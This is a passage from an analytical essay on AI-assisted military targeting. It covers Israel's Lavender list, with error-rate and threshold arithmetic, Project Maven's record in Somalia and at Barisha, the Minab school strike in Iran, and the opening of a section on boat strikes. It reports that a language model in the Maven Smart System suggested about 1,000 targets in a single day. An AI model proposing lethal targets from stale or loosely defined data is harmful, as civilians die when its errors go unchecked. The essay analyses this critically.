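| Civilians who could die per junior target | A preset number, up to 15 or 20 | Commanders assess each strike individually |
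| Strikes on homes | The first choice | No policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |

The military's side comes mostly from a statement the IDF sent to The Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). In it, the IDF denies using AI to identify militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist".

That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, of which Abraham obtained the footage and slides. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as "Colonel Yoav", described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the unit had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that humans made the decisions. The machine predicted who was a militant,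 though it may have been a forerunner of Lavender, which four of the officers said the military developed for the war that began in 2023.

The officers are less consistent about how Lavender was used. They said that the military approved automatic use of its lists about two weeks into the war. But one officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, which leaves hardly any time for it to have followed the approval. Another said that the tracking programs did not include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza. The officers also gave different figures for the permitted civilian deaths, but they may have been remembering different days, since one said that the number fell to five after the first week and then rose again. Officers who served in different rooms could easily disagree like this,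 but because they do, nobody can say how many strikes followed from a Lavender score.

Their central claims still deserve considerable weight. Several sources described their own actions and had little to gain by inventing them. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, drew on documents and more than a dozen people, and also raised questions about the systems' accuracy and a looser limit on civilian deaths.

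### What a 10% error means

The officers said intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had classified 90% of them correctly. The military then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

The 90% is a precision, the share of flagged people who were militants, because the sample came from people already flagged. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not militants. That is only 0.16% of Gaza's civilians, nearly the same false alarm rate as SKYNET's first random forest, whose flags would almost all have been wrong. Lavender's precision could be so much higher because militants in Gaza were at least a thousand times as common as couriers in Pakistan probably were.

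Sampling error alone makes the 3,700 figure uncertain. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95% range for the true error rate would run from about 7% to 14%, or from 2,600 to 5,200 people on the full list. A larger sample would narrow this range but would not help with more serious problems.

The staff reportedly counted Lavender as correct if it had identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer or a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. The staff had to judge each person from intelligence files, and if those files drew on the same phone data as Lavender's score, both could contain the same error.

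The sample also did not test for the most common mistake. B., a senior officer, said that most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or "just a random man". Lavender could correctly identify the phone's former owner as a militant, and the bomb could still kill the new owner. This error probably became more frequent as people fled their homes and lost or shared phones, and a check from the war's second week could not have detected the increase. Daran, the phone repairer in the earlier example, would be in particular danger, since the officers said Lavender sometimes flagged people for using a device that had once belonged to a Hamas operative.

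The 3,700 would be the number of people wrongly flagged, not the number killed by mistake. Not everyone on the list died, but the military bombed flagged men at home, and if a flagged man was a civilian, so was everyone else in the house.

### Moving the threshold

The sample applied only to the threshold in use when the staff drew it, and B. said that the threshold changed. On days when the officers ran out of people with high enough scores, they attacked at a lower threshold, and their superiors "really shouted" at them for more targets.

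The effect is easy to underestimate because the people added are those whose classification is least certain. The figures below are invented, except for the 37,000 people in the middle row, a number the officers reported.

| Lowest score flagged | People flagged | Militants | Civilians | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 14,250 | 750 | 95% |
| 80 | 37,000 | 29,650 | 7,350 | 80% |
| 70 | 77,000 | 39,650 | 37,350 | 51% |

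The model and everyone's scores are the same in all three rows. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 makes the list about two and a half times as long but flags nearly ten times as many civilians. An officer who had checked a sample at 90 could truthfully say that the system was 95% accurate, but it would be much less accurate for the people added by lowering the threshold.

B. said that the military also broadened its definition of an operative at times, and that Lavender then began to flag civil defence workers and police officers. Such people are normally civilians under the law. Suppose that of every 100 people flagged, 80 are fighters, 12 are police or rescue workers and eight have nothing to do with Hamas. Under the law, 20 of the flags are wrong. If the secret definition includes the police and rescue workers, only eight count as wrong, so the military can raise its measured accuracy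 by loosening the definition.

A loose definition does further harm if engineers use it to train the software. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team's examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. The software would then have learned to look for the calling habits of people with civilian jobs and flagged others with similar habits.

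Neither change necessarily needed a decision by a senior officer, and a general who reviewed the model would have found it unchanged. One officer said that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". He later thought this was a serious decision to leave to someone of his rank.

### The database of dead fighters

In August 2025 reporters published the closest thing so far to an official record of whom the war had killed. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, used figures from a classified database kept by Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. The database named 47,653 people the directorate considered active in the two armed wings. Sources said the names came from the groups' internal documents, which the army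 had acquired. The reporters could not verify those documents and saw only the totals.

In May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The reporters divided one figure by the other and concluded that at least 83% of the dead were civilians, or 86% excluding the probable deaths.

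"At least" is too strong. The intelligence sources said that the database missed militants whom nobody could identify by name, as well as people who fought without belonging to either group. The Health Ministry's total may also be too low, possibly by tens of thousands, which would raise the civilian share. But in 2024 Netanyahu publicly put the ratio at about one civilian for each militant. For that to be true of the 53,000, the database would have to be missing some 17,600 dead militants, twice as many as it recorded.

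The army had earlier announced higher figures, including 17,000 militants killed by August 2024 and 20,000 by January 2025. An official security source said that the early counts relied on field commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The Intercept's source described a similar practice in Operation Haymaker, where American forces reportedly recorded unidentified dead men as enemies. The Israeli military did later build a second count that required a name and a specific piece of intelligence for each death it listed as certain.

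The army confirmed that the database existed. When first questioned in late July, it did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect, but gave no others. Other evidence is consistent with the database. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) used data from Acled, an independent monitor of political violence, for the months after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025. In January 2026, according to Ben Daniel, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted an overall death toll of about 70,000, after routinely disputing the ministry's figures during the fighting.

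The civilian casualty ratio of 83% mostly reflects the decision to strike men at home and the number of relatives the military was willing to kill, and depends little on Lavender's error rate. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. A hundred strikes on such houses would kill 1,100 people. If every nomination was right, 91% of the dead would be civilians. If 10% of the nominations were wrong, the share would be 92%, and if half were wrong, about 95%. The ratio also includes deaths from artillery, ground fighting and strikes on high-rises that had nothing to do with Lavender.

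The database could still provide a proper test of Lavender. Someone with access to both could check how many of the people Lavender flagged in the autumn of 2023 appear in the groups' own membership records, which depend much less on phone data than an analyst's file does. Membership records can be out of date and may include men who never fought, but they would be a far better check than the original sample. If the military has made this comparison, it has not published the result.

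### Lawful aid or failed verification

Defenders of the systems start from a rule the IDF stated in its reply to the Guardian, that a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. Under this rule his rank does not matter, and one of the critical officers agreed that killing any Hamas soldier is "clearly permitted". Defenders see software that sorts intelligence as no more suspect than a card index, as long as an analyst verifies the result and a commander weighs the harm. *Beyond The Headlines*, a legal commentary from 2024, calls such tools "nonweaponized" AI and argues that much of the alarm comes from misunderstanding how armed forces work.

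Woodcock and Rehak reach the opposite conclusion, that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* revises its author's earlier defence, which held that the Gospel played a limited role in targeting. The reports on Lavender challenged that assumption, and he now thinks the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. He adds that outsiders cannot settle the matter unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

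The IDF and the officers disagree less about the law than about what happened in the targeting rooms. The IDF's statement describes what its directives require of analysts, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts can be accurate, but only the officers' account is relevant to whether anyone verified a particular target.

If the officers are right, the checking was inadequate. Listening for a man's voice would reveal that a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not that it had passed to his brother. The check therefore caught almost none of the errors in which a man was wrongly flagged. "I had zero added value as a human," B. said. Such checking is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets or with the Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 ruling.

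An officer who defended the practice said that there was no time to examine every junior militant. Reviewing all 37,000 men on the list at 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours. At an hour each, a hundred analysts working ten hours a day would have needed 37 days. A delay that long matters in a war, but most of these men were at home when the military attacked them, and the hurry came largely from the military's own demand for targets.

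B. made a better argument, that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because "the machine did it coldly." Grieving analysts may well have chosen worse than Lavender did. But under the old procedure they would have chosen only a few dozen people, so even a 50% error rate would have meant a few dozen mistakes at most. For this reason, Ben Daniel argues that lawyers who examine strikes one at a time learn very little about the total. The duty to verify can cover the total, though, if lawyers apply it to the decision to adopt a list that the military already believed was 10% wrong.

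The preset allowances raise a separate problem of proportionality. American forces also used such allowances. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against ISIS, said that the figure for a low-level commander was typically zero and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. In that system, the number determined who had to approve the strike. The Israeli officers said they were permitted to kill up to 20 people along with one junior militant without asking anyone senior or weighing the militant's importance. The IDF denies making such assessments by category.

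### The 2026 testimony

In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival. Its directors, Abraham and Szor, wrote in *‘NAZA’* (2026) that the film shows the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. According to the website NAZA Documentary, 24 intelligence officers testify in the film, four times as many as spoke for the Lavender report, though some may be the same people.

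The IDF rejected the film's allegations on 11 September and said that only people select and approve strikes. A longer reply followed on 1 October. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military denied approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths. *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports the military's main objections: the witnesses were junior, saw only the early stages of a long process, and might remember a first estimate of civilian deaths without knowing what precautions came later. The IDF also complained that the film gave no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it described, so nobody could check them.

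These objections are reasonable, and the one about early estimates could explain some of the most shocking numbers. They are weaker against the claims about Lavender, because nomination is an early stage and these witnesses worked on it.

The wording of the denial has also changed. In 2024 the IDF said it had no AI system that identified militants or tried to predict whether a person was one. In October 2026 it said that AI "does not determine whether an object or a person is designated as a target". A program that scored everyone in Gaza and passed the highest scorers to an officer for a 20-second review would contradict the first statement but not the second.

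## Project Maven, from Somalia to the Minab school

American officials talk fairly freely about Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets with AI, but they rarely disclose which strikes it contributed to. This makes its errors hard to count. Outsiders have had to compare totals for a whole country before and after Maven arrived, or study single strikes that were later linked to it.

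### Image recognition and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon set up Maven in 2017, and the name now covers two kinds of software. One is *computer vision*, which recognises objects in images. Engineers train a model on many hours of drone video and other imagery, and the model then marks similar objects in new footage. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which adopted the project, uses such models to find and track targets in satellite pictures, video and radar data.

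The other is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars, describes it as a single tool that combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sources to speed up decisions. Twenty soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do work that had once taken 2,000. By February 2026 it also contained Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

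The two parts can fail in different ways. A vision model can label a shape as a truck, but somebody still has to decide whose truck it is. The Smart System's proposals depend on the intelligence records fed into it, so a record that has been wrong for years can enter a new target list without anyone making a new mistake.

Most of what the public knows about Maven's early years comes from the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026. She told Tech Policy Press that General Jack Shanahan directed the project while a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, ran it day to day. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its role in targeting, and Palantir took its place.

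In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus that cites Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target, or only that staff used it to look at a map.

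### Somalia before and after December 2017

According to Manson, Maven's vision models reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In Somalia they went to Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. The United States had by then been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, with raids and drones for over a decade. Engineers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, and she writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". She presumably means the risks to the programme rather than to Somalis.

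Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. The Intercept published the results in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first two rows and the last row below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and dividing those figures gives the other rows.

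| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher average number of deaths per strike.

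The increase in deaths per strike is weak evidence that targeting got less accurate. Roughly nine of the 64 strikes before December 2017 harmed civilians, compared with at least 31 of the 153 afterwards. The strikes that harmed civilians did not become deadlier, killing nearly three civilians on average in the earlier period and about two and a half in the later one. The rise in the share of harmful strikes may also be due to chance, because a gap this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had never changed.

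The increase in strikes is too large to be chance, but Maven is only one possible cause. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This lifted the near-certainty tests of President Obama's 2013 guidance there. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Each change could have produced more strikes without new software, and the first could easily have made the average strike more dangerous.

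The rule change came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes fifteen months under the strict rules with nine under the looser ones. A fairer comparison would set those nine months against the months just after December 2017, because the looser rules applied in both periods. That comparison would include few strikes, and a change in the fighting could still distort it. The choice of country also matters. Maven arrived in Iraq and Syria in the same month, but the war against ISIS was winding down there, so a simple before-and-after count might well have made the software look as if it saved lives.

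The counts may also be inaccurate. According to an analysis carried by Hiiraan Online, Airwars' broad criteria sometimes lead it to attribute other forces' strikes in Somalia to the United States. That warning was about figures for 2023. Such mistakes could explain the earlier rise only if they became much more common after 2017, which is possible but nobody has shown.

The official count is much harder to believe. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and commando missions over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. In at least one case, the command counted a dead person as a terrorist even though it apparently did not consider that person "associated with" al-Shabaab. An error rate calculated from such records would be close to zero regardless of how Maven performed.

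A better study would compare strikes that Maven contributed to with strikes made without it in the same months and under the same rules. But the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes the software aided. Without this information, Shabibi wrote, establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw conclusions is "nigh impossible". Even with it, a researcher would have to consider that commanders may have used Maven mainly for the harder cases.

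The military itself may not have complete records. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said her command was using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an investigation by The Independent and Airwars, says this was probably the US military's first public statement about using AI in individual strikes. In late 2024 the military accepted that one strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. Moore's statement does not establish whether software had proposed the place where they died. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

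Manson writes in her book that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures could mean that the models missed most of the objects in view or that most of the objects they marked were something else. The first kind of error does not endanger the people in a missed vehicle. The figures also may not apply to Somalia, because the models had been trained on its terrain.

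Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but his figures don't show that it made targeting less accurate either. They are consistent with the programme's purpose of finding more targets and striking them sooner. A force that finds twice as many targets with the same error rate kills twice as many people by mistake.

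### The car near Barisha

One early strike has a known connection with Maven. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat home from their work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound, and the people watching had missed the car. Maven's vision model detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack.

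Helicopters hit the car, killing the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR but never released the results.

As far as anyone knows, the software correctly marked a car, and a test of the model's accuracy would have scored the detection as a success. But if Barakat is telling the truth, people made a mistake when they decided what a car on that road at that moment must mean. A detection can push people towards such a mistake because it alerts them to something they have overlooked, in the middle of a raid, when nobody has time to watch the car for an hour. Without Maven, the three men might have driven home unnoticed.

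Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, with Manson's book. So during both reviews, Barakat and the reporters who took up his case had no reason to ask how the car had come to the commander's attention. They could dispute what the Americans had seen, but didn't know there was a detection to examine, or that someone might have kept a record of what the model marked and what the commander was told about it.

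### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security legal analysis of 26 March 2026 that draws on New York Times reporting, the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers were taken down and three public entrances were opened. A sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school had had an online presence for years, and its playground was visible in commercial satellite images.

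The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American commands with information on foreign military sites, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that listing to draw up the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

One analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, apparently by Bloomberg. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the analyst's note never reached the commanders.

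The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The trouble also affected Syria, where some of the target data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

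News reports have often blamed the error on old pictures. According to the New York Times, staff used imagery that was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the building had been separate from the base for at least three years, and the analyst noticed the difference that same year. If the date is right, the pictures probably already showed a school, and staff either didn't look closely at them or looked for confirmation of a label they already had.

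CNN's account of the days before the strike is more serious. Cohen's summer 2026 report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats the network's earlier finding that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the information on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. Two sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

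CNN's account and the story of the lost note describe separate failures. The note was specific but never reached anyone who could act on it, while the warnings CNN reported were general and did reach the people in charge. A commander didn't need to know there was a school in Minab to know that an old record needed checking. American doctrine makes target vetting optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

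The Law of War Manual's presumption of civilian status gave the school little protection, because the database label counted as information to the contrary and anyone who trusted it would have had no doubt. A lawyer reviewing the target from the same file would also have found nothing wrong. The warning about old data was the only thing in the system that should have restored the presumption, because a ten-year-old label is weak evidence of a building's present use.

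A third account is hard to reconcile with these two. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it sufficiently, according to the Reuters report in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). In this account, the strike would have been aimed at a person and based on fairly recent information, while the others describe an attack on a building that had been in a database for years. Both could be true, since a report that a commander was at the naval base might have led officers to target every building labeled as part of it. But the remedies differ, because updating the database would not correct a false tip about a commander, and only the Pentagon's records can establish which error came first.

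### The strike and the dead

The accounts also disagree about the attack. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., with 170 to 264 pupils present. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved children to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), which quotes the UN report at length, puts the attack between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m. and reports two hits on the school, with seven detonation points across the school and the base together. It says the first missile struck the lower floor and the second struck the upper floor, where children had gone for safety.

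In both accounts, the second missile killed children who had survived the first. A Tomahawk normally flies to coordinates that its crew sets before launch, so nobody on the ship was watching the playground. The Pentagon has not said whether planners programmed all the missiles together, which would mean nobody reconsidered after the first explosion, or separately, which would have given somebody a chance to.

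The number of dead depends on who is counting:

| Who gave the figure | Dead |
|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, as Reuters reported in September | More than 150, including about 120 schoolchildren |
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reported in September | 168, most of them children |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in the summer | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Just Security, 26 March | At least 165 children, teachers and parents |
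| UN fact-finding mission, 17 September | At least 156, most of them children |

The two versions of the state media's figure cannot both be right, and one may be a total misreported as the number of children. No final count exists. The UN mission's lower figure is the most cautious, and it doesn't depend on who fired the missiles or why.

### What part Maven played

No published evidence shows that Maven proposed the school as a target, but nobody has ruled it out. In March, officials said an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the error, although investigators were still looking into it. The other published claims, about the thousand suggestions on the first day and Maven's support for almost all the strikes, concern the war as a whole. They make it fairly probable that the school's coordinates passed through the Smart System at some stage, which doesn't contradict what the officials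 said about the cause of the error.

The software could have been involved in at least two ways. It might have nominated the school as a target using a label already in the DIA's records, or officers might have chosen the building themselves and used the system only to schedule the strike. Just Security's analysis raises the concern that, in the first case, a system that took in old labels without checking them may have "laundered" the error, making a decade-old entry look like the product of a new analysis.

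Preventing a repetition depends on knowing who or what chose the school. If Maven suggested it, its designers could add a check on the age of the underlying record. If officers picked it by hand, the check belongs in their procedures. The system's logs, assuming it keeps them, could show an investigator who or what first placed the building on the list. Admiral Brad Cooper's promise in March that humans would always make the final decision does not help with this question, because humans surely did approve this strike, on a building that had been falsely described.

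AI more plausibly contributed by speeding up target nomination. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September argued that AI may propose targets faster than people can check them. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, while the mechanisms for human review were underfunded. A command with a thousand suggested targets on the first day is under pressure to accept old data, which is what CNN's sources described.

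The school was a fixed building, so the staff could have checked it at any time in the ten years before the war, unlike a fighter on a road, who may leave within minutes. Shanahan, Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The shortage of trained people makes faster software attractive, but it also leaves fewer people to notice when a suggestion is wrong.

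Some targeting experts hope that more automation would help. Software could compare every entry in the target database with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. This seems a much safer use of AI than nomination because a false alarm would create extra work but kill nobody. If the software wrongly flagged one entry in twenty, analysts would have had to recheck 50 of the first day's 1,000 targets, which is perhaps a few days' work for one person. The Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report, but proposing targets faster would not have saved the school.

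### The UN finding and the American response

The most detailed official finding so far comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. The Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain leads the mission, whose three members are independent experts. For its report of 17 September 2026 (UN document A/HRC/63/61), investigators interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos, munitions and official Iranian statements. The report is hard to dismiss as biased toward Iran because most of it concerns crimes against humanity by the Iranian government.

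The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and, the same day, at Lamerd. The missiles at Lamerd killed 22 civilians at a sports complex and nearby homes. Central Command denies responsibility for that strike. At Minab, the mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes and concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact".

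This last finding rules out a defence based on Iran having a primary school next to a naval base. Defenders also have a legal duty to keep civilians away from military objectives where they can. If a missile aimed at the base had gone astray, much of the argument would be about the school's location and how much risk to it the attackers could accept. Since the missiles hit what their planners had aimed at, the error was in how the building had been described. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use them.

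The mission found that the failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence, because the Americans were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. It did not claim that anyone had meant to kill children. CNN's account of the bypassed warnings, if it is accurate, would support the finding of recklessness. Lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticised the mission's reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

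The UN fact-finding mission on Iran asked both governments to compensate victims in full and make sure that such acts did not happen again, according to a UN news service report in Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission's report does not bind either government. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said that it gave the findings no credibility and added that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. Neither reply disputed a specific fact about the school building. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News that quotes both replies, notes that the administration had not directly accepted responsibility for the school.

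President Trump's account has changed several times. He first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In June he said "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school. When asked in the summer whether he would release the investigation, he said he would have to speak to the generals and doubted there could be a conclusive report. He said old intelligence or a mistake by American forces was "possible", but suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated".

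### The inquiry that Central Command kept

The US military assesses the results of a strike in up to three stages, the first two of which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. According to CNN's sources, analysts had completed those two within a week. Their findings indicated that the United States was probably responsible, and evidence was already emerging that outdated intelligence was partly to blame.

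In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened. The sources said this stage almost always follows at once for a strike this prominent. By early July, nobody had ordered it. One source said that Central Command had "locked down" the investigation and stopped others from looking into the strike.

A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The Pentagon had announced a separate investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, and the official said it was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed someone with no part in the strike. This argument is reasonable, particularly because the DIA had supplied the wrong label and would have been reviewing its own work. But another source said the two reviews could have run at the same time. The DIA's review would not have assigned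 blame, but the general could have used it as evidence.

The sources suspected another motive, that officials avoided the most thorough review available because the last one had reached an unwelcome conclusion. In 2025 the DIA had carried out a third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and concluded that they had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, contrary to the President's claim. The assessment leaked, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The sources spoke anonymously, and some may have been defending the DIA, but the order of events is documented.

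The general submitted a first version of his report to Central Command in April. The US official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Cooper that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" of what had happened. In September, more than six months after the strike, the Pentagon had still published no findings. It had admitted its mistake in the 2021 Kabul strike less than three weeks after that attack.

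The known changes at Central Command since the war began have mostly made information harder to get. CNN's sources said the command and the Pentagon increasingly used classification powers meant for highly sensitive material to restrict basic information and planning details, which the services had previously shared. "I've never seen it used on stuff like this," one said. Officers from another service might recognise a bad entry in a target list, but only if they can see the list.

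### A secret label on a public building

Parents in Minab knew the building was a school, and anyone with an internet connection could have found out. But none of them knew that it was on an American target list, or that a database in the United States described it as part of a naval base, so they couldn't correct the error. Daran, the phone repairer in the earlier example, was in a similar position. However, an analyst would have had trouble learning the facts about his work that showed he was innocent, while the evidence that the building was a school was visible in satellite images.

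The United States could not reasonably have published its list of targets in Iran and invited objections, because Iran would have moved its equipment and strengthened its defences. Outsiders therefore could not correct the label, but secrecy does not explain why insiders failed to. A classified system can take in public information without disclosing its own, so a clerk could have checked the target list against a public map without revealing anything to Iran.

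Inside the military, more ordinary barriers stopped the correction. The analyst who saw the change recorded it in one system, while the people who chose targets worked in another. Classification makes such gaps worse because each system has its own access rules, and a person in one office often can't see whether a correction has reached the other. The analyst may well have believed that recording the change was enough.

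Secrecy after the strike can also make it harder for the military to find other outdated entries. CNN had reported that the commanders approved several strikes, including the one on the school, on the basis of old intelligence. Nobody outside the military knows how many other entries were out of date. If 1% of the first day's 1,000 suggestions rested on labels as old as the school's, that would be ten more buildings, and reporters would have less reason to investigate most of them because no children had died there. Investigators had interviewed the service members involved in the school strike, and their accounts could have helped other officers find such entries. In the summer, while American forces were still attacking Iran, only a handful of officers had permission to read those accounts.

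## Boat strikes against a secret list of groups

In its campaign against alleged drug boats, the American government has kept secret the names of most of the groups it says it is fighting. The public at least knew that the United States was attacking Iran when American missiles hit the school in Minab. The boat strikes began in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025 and later spread to the eastern Pacific. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) gives the latest death toll, at least 248, after a strike on 5 December 2026. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) lists the previous strike, on 30 November, as the 73rd that the military had disclosed, so the 5 December strike was probably the 74th.

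News agencies' counts of the dead differ slightly. After the 30 November attack, the Associated Press counted 246 and UPI at least 249. Reporters have little to check these figures against. Southern Command, which runs American operations in the region, called the six people it killed that day "narco-terrorists" but did not give their names or nationalities, or the exact location of the attack.

### The opinion and its list

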